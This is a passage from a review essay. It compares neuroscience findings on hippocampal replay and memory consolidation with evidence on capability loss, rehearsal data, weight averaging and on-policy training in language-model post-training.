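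Selective replay could also change what the neocortex learns. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, who updated the theory in 2016, noted that replay lets the brain weight experiences by its goals instead of by how often they happened. A rat that found food once and nothing a hundred times could then learn mostly about the food. Wang and colleagues' analysis implies the same for language models.

The hippocampus and the neocortex probably divide learning between them less neatly than the theory suggests. *Learning and consolidation across memory systems in brains and machines* points to growing evidence that each learns in several ways.

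### What predicts replay

People seem to replay weakly learned memories more than well-learned ones. For *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information* (2018), Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues taught 24 people the names and parts of 15 invented satellites and then tested them. The researchers used a brain scanner to record the pattern of hippocampal activity that each satellite evoked, then counted how often one of these patterns seemed to return while the participants rested.

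The worse a participant had remembered a satellite, the more their brain replayed its pattern. The correlation was small, averaging −0.145 across participants, but reliable. Twelve hours later, participants rested before the test this time, and they better remembered the satellites with more replay, with an average correlation of 0.112. Replay predicted improvement between the two sessions only in participants who had slept in between. Both correlations vanished when the researchers scrambled the satellites' labels, so the scans were probably detecting memories of individual satellites. The researchers did not manipulate replay, so the study cannot establish that it caused the better memory.

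Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, had four rats run 16 laps on one new track and one to eight laps on another, then recorded their hippocampal activity during sleep. Over 19 sessions, the rats replayed the 16-lap track about 1.9 times a minute and the other track about 1.1 times. The rats then returned to both tracks for about 15 minutes each and slept again. This time they replayed the 16-lap track less often than the other, at about 1.6 times a minute compared with 2.2.

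More experience therefore led to more replay while both tracks were new, but replay then decreased as they became familiar. The second result agrees with the satellite study, but the first seems to contradict it. The results could both hold if a memory needs a certain amount of experience before the hippocampus can replay it well, and loses priority once it is secure. Neither study tested this directly.

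Sleep comes after the experience, so some trace of the experience's importance has to last until then. Huelin Gorriz and colleagues compared two candidates for this trace. The number of times a rat replayed a track while still awake on it predicted which track it would favour in sleep. The number of theta sequences, brief sweeps of place-cell firing that occur while a rat runs, could not explain the reversal. These sequences were far more common on the 16-lap track at first (1,546 against 263), but the two tracks had almost equal numbers in the second run.

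In *Theta oscillations tag episodic memories for sleep-dependent consolidation*, Denis, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a tag in people. On two visits, 31 young adults learned 160 pairs of words and objects, then either napped or stayed awake for two hours. Recall fell by about 12% over the nap and 20% over the time awake. In the nap condition, theta activity (a rhythm of 3 to 8 cycles a second) had been stronger during learning for the pairs that participants later remembered than for those they forgot. There was no reliable difference in the waking condition.

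The evidence for the rest of the proposed chain is weaker. People with a larger theta response had more sleep spindles (short bursts of faster activity) timed to the slow waves of sleep (correlation 0.45), and people with more of these spindles retained more (correlation 0.43). But theta response and retention were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03). If theta affected memory only through the spindles, the expected correlation would be about 0.45 × 0.43, or 0.19, too small for a study of 31 people to detect reliably. The data are compatible with a theta tag, but also with two unrelated correlations.

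### Gain and need

Mattar and Daw (2018) approached selection from the other direction and worked out which replay would be the most useful. They treated each replay as a chance to improve a future choice, and ranked them by

priority = gain × need.

Gain is the extra reward an animal can expect per visit to a place because the replay has improved its choice there. Need is the number of times the animal can expect to visit that place, with later visits counting for less.

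Suppose a rat chooses left and right equally often at fork A, where left leads to four food pellets and right to two. It averages three pellets a visit. If one replay of a successful left turn would make it go left 90% of the time, its average would rise to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 pellets, a gain of 0.8. Replay would add more pellets per visit at fork B, but the rat seldom goes there. The rat passes fork C constantly but already chooses correctly there.

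| Fork | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The rat should replay A first. If a second replay of A would only raise the share of left turns from 90% to 95%, its gain would be 0.1 and its priority would drop to 0.2, so the rat should replay B next.

The rule fits much of the evidence. Gain shrinks as a place becomes familiar, which would explain why the rats' preference reversed, and it is larger for poorly learned material. Need is higher for places the animal expects to visit often. But to calculate the gain, an animal would have to know beforehand what a replay would teach it, so the rule is better understood as a standard for ideal selection than as a description of what neurons do.

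Barry and Love (2022), in *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation*, suggest how a brain might approximate such a rule by trial and error. They taught an image-recognition network ten new categories, with replay between rounds of training to imitate nights of sleep. A second, smaller model, representing the hippocampus, learned by reinforcement which categories to replay, based on how much replaying each one improved the network's performance. This could explain why consolidation favours weakly learned material without assuming that the brain labels any memory as weak. In their simulations, replay also helped most with newly acquired knowledge.

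### Disrupting the replay of one memory

Earlier experiments disrupted ripples during sleep and found that rats' spatial memory suffered. They interfered with all replay, so they could not show whether its content mattered. Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit*, disrupted the replay of one memory while largely sparing that of another the same animal had formed on the same day.

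*Reactivation content is important for consolidation of spatial memory* (Gridchyn, 2018), a doctoral thesis on this work, describes how four rats searched for food on two "cheeseboards", boards with many holes and food in one of them. The food's location on each board changed daily, and the rats usually learned both locations within two or three trials. They then rested for four hours while a computer decoded each burst of hippocampal activity as it began. If it decoded a burst with high confidence as belonging to one board, the control, it left the burst alone. Otherwise it switched on a light that disrupted the burst by acting on neurons that the researchers had made sensitive to light.

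After the rest, the rats spent three minutes on each board with no food present. On 18 of 21 days, they searched near the right hole for longer on the control board than on the disrupted board. When the food returned, they took a more direct first route to it on the control board on 16 days. The effect was real but inconsistent, and on a few days the rats did better on the disrupted board.

During learning, many place cells shift their activity towards the food. After the rest, 67% of the cells for the control board fired closer to the food than they had at the start of learning, compared with about half of those for the disrupted board. The disrupted board's map was also less stable. Once the rats had relearned where the food was, however, that map resembled its original as closely as the control board's map did.

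One weakness is that during the unwanted replay, the light suppressed some cells and made others fire more, so cells for both boards were active together. This jumbled replay, as well as the missing replay, may have harmed the disrupted memory. Gridchyn considers this unlikely, since cells for the control board also took part in the jumbled bursts and that memory survived. But the control board also had its normal replays to counteract any damage, while the disrupted board had few. A cleaner test would block a memory's replay without scrambling it.

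### Lost access or lost storage?

The return of the original map suggests that the rats had kept the memory but could not retrieve it. Csicsvari, who led the research group, said in IST Austria's *The librarian of memory* (2020) that the disruption "didn't erase the representation of memory itself". On this view, the hippocampus has to find the right map when the animal enters a room, and replay strengthens that ability.

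The rats' behaviour partly supports this. On the first trial of relearning, they did worse on the disrupted board than when fully trained but better than on their first attempt of the day, so they had kept some of what they had learned. The speed of relearning is inconclusive because the original learning took only two or three trials, which left almost no room for the savings that Hetherington and Seidenberg found in networks.

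Relearning could also explain the map's return. The hippocampus might build a similar map again when the board and the food's location are the same, even if nothing of the first map remained. Gridchyn's analysis excluded cells whose firing had stayed the same throughout learning, so the board's layout alone cannot explain the result, but the analysis does not rule out relearning. A stronger test would look for the old map before any retraining, for instance by giving the rat a reminder that did not reveal where the food was.

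The experiment lasted less than a day, and a memory that survives four hours without normal replay may still fade over weeks. But the experiment does show that failing a recall test is poor evidence that a memory has been erased.

### Evidence against a simple account

Some attempts to block replay do not affect memory. Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, used electrical pulses to interrupt ripples while rats were awake. In one task, five rats visited four arms of an eight-arm maze and then had to find the other four. They completed 68% of trials without error when the pulses interrupted their ripples, 73% when the pulses came too late to do so, and 72% with no pulses. The differences were well within chance. The disruption also made no difference in a second task, in which rats had to learn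 each day which four arms held food, or in a third task.

The memories in these tasks had to last minutes, or at most a session. In other experiments, disrupting awake ripples slowed rats' learning of a rule over several days, and Deceuninck and colleagues suggest that the effect of awake replay builds up over longer periods. Their results therefore narrow the possible role of awake replay but do not conflict with Gridchyn's findings on rest and sleep.

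Disrupting a rat's ripples might also leave some replay intact. Widloski and Foster identified replays only by smooth paths in the decoded activity of place cells. In recordings from three rats, about 20% of the replays they examined had neither a ripple nor a burst of firing. The ripples clustered around particular places in the replayed path, so they may mark the parts of a replay that matter for consolidation. All these recordings came from awake animals, and replay during sleep could differ.

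Learning can also be impaired while replay stays intact. Joshi, Comrie and colleagues (2025) found this in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, when they interfered with the timing of neural firing within the theta rhythm. Replay evidently cannot make up for every fault in how the brain recorded an experience.

The most awkward finding for the comparison with neural networks concerns interference. Two influential studies by Ellenbogen and colleagues had reported that sleep protects memories from later learning, as interleaved replay should. In *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020) repeated the second study with 97 students, more than twice the original number. The students memorised 60 word pairs, such as CARPET–BUBBLE. Twelve hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake, they learned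 new partners for some of the same words, such as CARPET–PAPER. Barnes and Underwood had used the same kind of task.

Before the new learning, students who had slept recalled 73% of the original words they were tested on, and students who had not slept recalled 62%. After it, recall fell by 17 percentage points in the sleep group and 15 points in the other group. Sleep had improved memory but had not made it more resistant to interference. Bailes and colleagues could not rule out a small protective effect, but their study had about a 90% chance of detecting one as large as the one in the original study. Barry and Love note that replay is often proposed as the reason animals avoid catastrophic forgetting, but that this explanation still lacks empirical support.

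### Replaying only what is similar

A brain that can't replay everything it knows might do well to replay mainly the memories that new learning endangers. Saxena and colleagues tested this idea in artificial networks. They trained a simple network to recognise eight kinds of clothing and then taught it a ninth, boots. When they trained it only on boots, it forgot sneakers and sandals faster than trousers. They measured each old class's similarity to boots by comparing the average activity each produced in the network's hidden layer, and they replayed the most similar classes most often.

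The table gives the share of test images that the network recognised after each kind of training.

| Images in each pass | Number | Boots | Sneakers and sandals | Other old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots only | 6,000 | 100% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| All classes equally | 54,000 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 83.7% |
| Boots, with old classes equally | 350 | 93.2% | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Boots, with old classes weighted by similarity | 350 | 93.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% |

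The last two rows come close to the two-copy test of whether the choice of rehearsal matters. Both used the same number of boots and the same amount of replay. Changing only the proportions of the old classes raised recognition of sneakers and sandals by 12 percentage points, without measurably reducing recognition of the others. The similarity-weighted set also did as well as a set about 150 times larger. A more complex network that learned to recognise cats after other animals and vehicles gave a similar result with 2,400 images instead of 45,000.

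These networks sorted small pictures into a handful of classes, so the size of the saving may not carry over to other systems. The mixture also still included the dissimilar classes, with fewer examples of each. The experiment does not justify leaving them out, because the network forgot them almost completely without any replay.

No one knows whether brains select memories this way. Saxena and colleagues suggest that they could do so because recently active neurons stay easier to excite for a while. Old memories that share many neurons with the new experience would then be more likely to reactivate, without any part of the brain having to compare memories or keep a list of them.

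### Memories that stay in the hippocampus

In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue that some memories are better left in the hippocampus than replayed to the neocortex. An animal should remember the safe route to a particular water hole, but it should also learn which features of a landscape usually indicate water. If the neocortex learned every detail of every episode, it would learn coincidences along with regularities, a failure that machine-learning researchers call overfitting, and its predictions about new places would get worse.

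They conclude that consolidation should favour whatever helps the animal generalise. Unpredictable details can stay in the hippocampus, which would help explain why some memories seem to depend on it permanently. Mattar and Daw's rule instead favours replay that increases reward, so a surprising event can be well worth replaying if it improves a choice the animal will often face. A brain could pursue both benefits. The evidence for the newer theory comes from simulations that reproduce earlier findings. Janelia, the research campus where part of the team worked, described experiments to test the theory's predictions as the next step.

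### Brains and training runs

People and artificial neural networks show some of the same patterns of interference. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) had about 300 people and matching networks learn where imaginary plants grew in summer and winter. The rule was that each plant's two locations were a fixed angle apart on a circle. A second set of plants then followed either the same rule or one whose angle differed by 30 or 180 degrees. Similar rules made the second set easier to learn, but they also made people more likely to misapply the second rule to the first set. The networks showed the same pattern more strongly, losing the first rule completely when the second was similar and keeping it when the two were far apart.

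People and neural networks differ in which order of training works best. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people learned several sequences of events better when they trained in long blocks, but a simulated network lost one sequence when it trained on another this way. Interleaving may matter less for a learner that can keep its tasks separate.

Replay in the animal experiments also differs from replay in post-training in what it preserves. The animals mostly replayed something they had learned that day, which seemed to help the new memory last. A developer who replays pretraining data is trying to protect old knowledge from new training. Complementary learning systems theory covers both cases because it proposes that the neocortex mixes older material in with the new, but the rat experiments provide little evidence about the replay of older material. Similarity-weighted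 replay is the closer parallel to post-training, and the evidence for it comes from artificial neural networks.

Brains may also have a second place to store memories they do not replay. The rats' disrupted map returned, and Sun and colleagues theorize that the hippocampus can hold some memories indefinitely. A language model stores what it has learned only in its weights, which training changes directly. The developer can keep the old data or an earlier copy of the model, but the model in use cannot draw on either.

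The brain keeps changing which memories it replays. The rats' replay preference between two tracks reversed within a day as the tracks became familiar, and in Mattar and Daw's scheme the priorities change after every replay. Developers, by contrast, usually choose the replay data before training begins. A fixed set can keep using tokens on skills that are not at risk of being lost, even when it has no examples of a skill that starts to fail halfway through training. Replay schedulers inspired by memory research can update the selection during training, but they need some measure of each skill to estimate how much rehearsing it would help.

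## What do language models lose in post-training, and what do training recipes rehearse?

A developer who chooses the replay data in advance has to guess which skills the new training will damage. Early work treated the damage as a general side effect of alignment and measured it with a few benchmarks. Later studies tested many capabilities separately and found uneven losses. For example, a model can keep its scores on knowledge tests while getting much worse in other languages. Models that learn from their own attempts also usually forget less than models that imitate answers from elsewhere, even without replay.

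### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the ability a model loses on ordinary tasks when a developer trains it to follow human preferences. OpenAI ran into it in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and responded with rehearsal. As Phan, Yang and colleagues describe in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), OpenAI mixed the original pretraining objective into the reinforcement learning. In outline, training then maximises

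reward − β × (KL from the earlier model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text),

where β and γ set the strength of the last two terms. The KL term holds the model's answers to the current prompts near their old form. The last term is ordinary replay, and its purpose was to reduce drift further than the KL penalty could alone.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied the alignment tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data is public. They first fine-tuned the model on conversations and then trained it to be helpful and harmless by rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on it before writing the next batch. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose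 at first and then fell, so a developer who checked only those questions, and only early in training, would have missed the problem.

Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, LoRA, and distillation from the earlier model all reduced the loss of capabilities, but they also reduced the reward.

### Averaging the weights

The remedy with the best balance between reward and forgetting needed no further training. Lin and colleagues averaged each weight's values from before and after RLHF:

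θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after.

This gives the old model when α is 0 and the new one when α is 1. In the three-weight example, the weights were (0, 0, 0) before the new task and (1, 1, 1) after it. Averaging them equally gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which cuts the squared error on each old skill from 1 to 0.25. But the model's output on the new task also falls from 3 to 1.5.

Large networks can do better than this because their two versions may rely on partly different features of the input, and the average can use both. Lin and colleagues argue that averaging helps most where the old and new tasks share features, and they expect this sharing in the lower layers. When they averaged only those layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They then used different values of α for different parts of the network, which further improved the balance between them.

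Replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even when Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as there was RLHF data. They suggest that the replayed text, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample. Bethune and colleagues got better results with small amounts of replay, but they measured average loss, not a particular skill such as translation.

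*CapTrack* later compared several ways of merging a fine-tuned Llama model with its original and found that none avoided the tradeoff. Giving more weight to the original reduced forgetting but also reduced performance on the new legal tasks. Averaging exercises no capability, so it isn't rehearsal, and the developer can't use α to choose directly which skills to keep.

### Losses by capability

*CapTrack* gives the most detailed account of which capabilities models lose. It covers seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights, that their developers had already post-trained. The researchers trained them further on legal or medical material, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, or both in sequence, and tested them on 28 benchmarks. They report changes relative to the original score, so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as −10%.

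Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage. The table shows its average effect on each family after legal training.

| Capability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | Little change |
| Performance across languages | −29.4% | Little change | Fell |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Share of the key points an answer covers | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
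| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |

Mathematics and code account for most of the losses in the first row, so models kept more of their factual knowledge than one might infer from that row. Reading comprehension and faithfulness to a source also changed little. Performance in long conversations fell more. Llama's score for keeping track of earlier instructions fell by 16.6% and Gemma's by 10.2%. Larger models did not consistently forget less.

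The usual tests can miss a large loss in capability. After legal training, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard test of knowledge and 0.7% higher on one of instruction following, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

*CapTrack* counts unsupported claims and hedging phrases but does not directly measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A developer who wants to preserve calibration would need a separate test.

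Some of the measured changes may not be losses, since shorter answers suit some uses. In another test, the researchers cut the question off the end of each prompt and checked whether the model still tried to respond. Gemma's score fell by 54.9% after supervised fine-tuning because the model refused more often. Refusing makes it less helpful, but could also count as caution. The researchers note that models whose default behaviour had shifted a lot often performed as well as before when prompted suitably.

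With the same amount of data and the same settings, the average loss was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning. DPO also raised scores on a legal benchmark more, by an average of 4.3% across the seven models, compared with 2.3% for supervised fine-tuning. The medical results were less favourable to DPO. On a test of causal claims in research papers, supervised fine-tuning improved all seven models, while DPO made two of them worse.

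DPO also reversed some of the earlier damage. When it followed supervised fine-tuning, Llama's deficit in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its answers covered 4.8% more of the key points than the original model's. The scores alone don't show whether training on the preference data taught the model these behaviours again or restored defaults it could still produce.

### Mixed results from general data

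Half of the 60,000 supervised examples and 60% of the 126,000 preference pairs in the *CapTrack* training sets were replay, meaning general data rather than legal or medical data. When the researchers removed this general data and kept the training budget the same, some capabilities got worse and others got better. Replay tended to increase forgetting in default behaviour and in the handling of instructions and formats.

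They also replaced the legal mixture with an equal amount of Tulu 3, a public collection of general instruction data. This again gave no consistent benefit. Tulu 3 reduced the losses when questions were reworded but slightly increased them in mathematics and reasoning.

One likely reason is that general data is not necessarily data the models have seen before. Meta, Google and Alibaba trained these models on their own examples, so Tulu 3's answers may have been as unfamiliar to them as the legal ones, just as another model's corpus was to Llama in the Verilog experiment. The result is weak support for the hypothesis, because changing the data changed which capabilities survived, but the researchers changed the new material at the same time.

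### Learning from the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has just written, which researchers call on-policy data. Two studies from 2025 found that this causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on answers from other sources.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. After each run they tested the model on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. The imitation runs trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

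The table gives the changes for the two larger models, in percentage points. The columns for other tasks show averages.

| Model and new task | Imitation: new task | Imitation: other tasks | RL: new task | RL: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
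| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained by imitation, and in three of the six cases they also learned more, so the difference is not explained by their learning less. Too high a learning rate alone does not explain the forgetting under imitation either. In a related test, lowering the rate reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

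Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached the same conclusion in a different way. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, by reinforcement learning or by imitation, with many different settings. They then compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping the old ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no change in the old ones, while imitation improved it but made the old ones worse. A model that controls a simulated robot arm showed the same pattern.

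### Why on-policy training changes less

Many new tasks have more than one good answer, and the two methods lead a model to different ones. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that B and C are both correct. If it samples its own answers and learns only from the correct ones, it will move towards giving B 75% of the time and C 25%, which preserves its three-to-one preference for B over C. If it instead imitates a teacher who always answers C, it has to reverse that preference.

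The KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones is about 0.92 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. This reverses the direction used earlier by averaging over the new model's answers instead of the old model's. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct samples always gives the set of fully correct answers closest to the old ones by this measure. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest solution the model can represent.

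They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a label for an even number. Next, they trained it further on only the digits. The KL divergence between the old and new answers about digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. Measures of how far the weights had moved were much worse predictors, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

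In the most informative test, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network to imitate labels they had calculated to be both correct and as close as possible to its existing answers. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The set of answers the model learns is therefore what protects old skills, and reinforcement learning is one way of finding a suitable set.

Chen and colleagues agree about on-policy data but are less sure about the link between KL and forgetting. The correlation between the two across their runs was only 0.52. When the smallest Llama model learned general knowledge, imitating the larger model led to a higher KL than imitating its own filtered answers (48 against 39) but less forgetting (29 points against 35). Removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

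### Later studies and exceptions

Most later work supports the basic finding. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning on a family of DeepSeek reasoning models barely reduced their ability to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared two ways for a model to learn programming from a version of itself acting as teacher. Learning on-policy gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting than GRPO did. The model learned less and forgot more when it imitated answers the teacher had written in advance.

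*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together, in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model. As the model learned to answer science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than imitation did, but it was also slower to teach the task. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage in practice may therefore come from developers stopping training before the model has changed much.

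On-policy data does not always prevent forgetting, however. The rejection sampling that Lin and colleagues used also trains on the model's own fresh answers, yet their model showed a substantial alignment tax. The training goal may explain why the results differ. Rewarding correct arithmetic can leave most of a model's habits unchanged, whereas rewarding answers that please people can change almost every answer, and each round of selecting the best answer moves the model further from where it started. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything it already did.

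Generating new answers during training is not strictly necessary to limit forgetting. In *CapTrack*, DPO used a fixed set of answers and still caused little forgetting. Its loss function compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, which may be another way of keeping the changes small. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a similar method without the frozen copy, and it caused about as much forgetting as imitation did. *CapTrack* also tested GRPO on three mid-sized models and found an average drop of about 4%, similar to DPO's. Llama's drop was larger in following instructions and keeping to required formats.

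### When practice works as rehearsal

On-policy training exercises whatever skills the model uses in its attempts. A model that practises mathematics by writing out solutions also practises English, arithmetic and step-by-step explanation, so the training implicitly rehearses these skills. The model gets no practice in Japanese or in declining requests, so if those abilities survive, it is because the training disturbed them very little.

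The answers also need to be resampled during training. Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the model once, before training, and kept the correct ones. Training on this fixed set still caused severe forgetting, with losses of 7 to 35 points on other tasks in the smallest Llama model. When they drew a new set at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. The correct samples should be close to the model's existing answers, but the fixed set had at most five for each prompt, and a model that sees the same few repeatedly can learn those exact answers instead of the wider range they were sampled from.

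This fixed set also differed from self-generated replay, because it contained only answers to the new task.

More basically, on-policy training only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If it has never learned Welsh, its attempts at Welsh will earn no reward, so it will have nothing to learn from. Developers then have to train it on examples from elsewhere, which carries a greater risk of forgetting.

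These results show that two copies of a model can learn the same task from the same prompts, without rehearsing any old data, and still keep very different amounts of their earlier skills depending on the training method. An experiment that compares choices of replay data therefore has to hold both the training method and the new data fixed.

### A KL penalty on the wrong prompts

Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning and calculate it on the prompts the model is currently training on. Phan and colleagues argue that this penalty does not necessarily protect the model's other skills.

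In the three-weight model, the weights (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 3) both give the answer 3 to the new task, so a penalty measured on the new task's input is the same for both. But (1, 1, 1) damages both old skills, while (0, 0, 3) damages neither. Only a penalty measured on inputs for the old skills can distinguish them.

This is consistent with the finding that KL on the new task predicts forgetting. Training runs that change the model's answers on the new task more may well cause more forgetting on average, but any particular old skill can still change.

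Phan and colleagues looked for such drift in models that work with both images and text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about images using only rewards for reasoning, with no KL penalty. Scores rose on seven of nine benchmarks, but fell from 65.1 to 57.6 on LISA, which tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a description refers to, and from 39.5 to 38.6 on a text-recognition benchmark.

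Their remedy, RECAP, replays general data during the reinforcement learning and adjusts how much each objective counts. For every objective it compares the average loss over two successive periods and computes

score = (earlier loss / recent loss) + (fluctuation in the loss / sum of the two averages).

Objectives whose loss is still falling or fluctuating get more weight than those whose loss has levelled off. Phan and colleagues found, for instance, that the model quickly learned to put its answers in the required format, after which rewarding the format further was of little use.

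| Training | Locating objects (LISA) | Reading text | Reasoning (MMMU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 |
| Equal replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Equal replay with KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 |

The replay data included both object location and text recognition. Replay restored the ability to locate objects, but equal replay left the text recognition score slightly lower than no replay did. Adding a KL penalty restored the text recognition score but lowered the reasoning score by 2.3 points. RECAP beat equal replay on all nine benchmarks.

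None of these runs used a KL penalty without replay, so they do not directly test the claim that such a penalty fails. It is also unclear why RECAP does better, because at its default setting the weights differ only slightly once training has settled. For example, if one objective has levelled off and another has a fluctuation term of 0.3, the second counts for only about 6% more.

The formula also gives less weight to skills the model is losing, even though RECAP is meant to prevent forgetting and should give them more. If the loss on an old skill rises from 1 to 1.25 between the two periods, its score is about 0.88, compared with 1 for a skill whose loss is steady.

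### What published recipes rehearse

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* describes how Locai Labs, a British company, adapted the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model to use a computer's command line, speak Welsh and understand British customs. The report breaks down its replay data by source, and the table lists the three sources alongside the mixtures in *CapTrack* and RECAP.

| Recipe | What the model rehearses | Share | Purpose |
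|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter-N | Nemotron's own answers to chat and instruction prompts | 7% of examples | Keep conversation and instruction following |
| Jupiter-N | Nemotron's own reasoning | 2% of examples | Keep step-by-step reasoning |
| Jupiter-N | Part of Nemotron's original post-training data | 13% of examples | Keep instruction following |
| *CapTrack*, supervised | General instruction data | 50% of examples | Balance legal or medical data |
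| *CapTrack*, DPO | General preference data | 60% of examples | Balance legal or medical data |
| RECAP | Images for locating objects and reading text | Equal sampling from each data source | Keep perception while learning to reason |

Replay shares are hard to compare. Replay makes up 22% of Jupiter-N's examples but only about 10% of its tokens, because the command-line examples are about 20,000 tokens each. The training program used sequences of 2,048 tokens. If it cut longer examples off at that length instead of splitting them, replay made up closer to 30% of the tokens used in training.

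Jupiter-N kept the skills that Locai Labs chose to rehearse. Its score on a demanding instruction-following test rose from 37.4% to 41.8% without reasoning mode, and its score on school mathematics rose from 93.6% to 94.0% with it. Its score on a Welsh knowledge test rose from 56% to 61%. Locai Labs first tested the mixture on a 4-billion-parameter model, but the results for the large model compare it only with the original Nemotron. The company also used LoRA and a low learning rate, so replay may not fully explain these results.

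The tests also leave out skills that the recipe might have harmed. Nemotron officially supports seven languages, including French and Japanese, but the benchmarks for Jupiter-N cover only English and Welsh. In *CapTrack*, performance across languages was among the first capabilities to decline. The replay data for Jupiter-N was not chosen to protect multilingual performance, so neither the recipe nor the results give much reason to assume that it survived.

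Other developers disclose less. Phan and colleagues found that several open reasoning models were worse at perception than the original models, but MiMo-VL stayed close to its original. They suspect that its developers protected these skills by mixing several kinds of task into the reinforcement learning. The developers have not published how they sampled or weighted the tasks, so outsiders cannot check this. Phan and colleagues also note that researchers weight rewards differently from one project to the next without explaining why.

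To know what a model rehearsed, outsiders need the names of its datasets, the number of tokens from each, where the answers came from, the loss applied to them and the stage of training that used them. To know what the rehearsal achieved, they would also need results from the same training without rehearsal, on skills the developer did not choose to protect.

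## Does the choice of replayed examples change which capabilities survive?

Several studies come close to comparing two copies of a model that differ only in which examples they rehearse. In the clearest one, a replay set that covered everything the model had learned protected more of it than an equally large set that covered half. The evidence is more mixed on whether selecting the examples a model is forgetting helps. Most of this evidence comes from continued pretraining, some from fine-tuning on particular tasks, and none from alignment fine-tuning.

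### Breadth against depth

Wang and colleagues ran the closest controlled comparison, using their invented biographies in continued pretraining. The model had been pretrained on five biographies of each of 100,000 people, which stated the same facts in different words, and it now had to learn about new people. The researchers compared two replay sets of 100,000 biographies each. One contained a single biography of every old person, and the other contained two biographies of each person in one half of the group and none of the other half. They tested both sets at three replay shares, with the same new data.

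The table shows results on old facts for a Qwen model with 500 million weights. The first two result columns count answers with a correct first token, and the last two count fully correct answers.

| Replay share | First token: everyone once | First token: half the people twice | Full answer: everyone once | Full answer: half the people twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 95.1% | 82.6% | 76.5% | 58.8% |
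| 20% | 94.9% | 82.8% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 59.7% |

Without replay, the model got the first token right for 25% of the old facts and the full answer for 5%. It learned about the new people equally well with either replay set. In this experiment, changing the coverage of the replay set changed first-token accuracy by about 12 percentage points, while raising the replay share from 10% to 33% changed it by less than one point.

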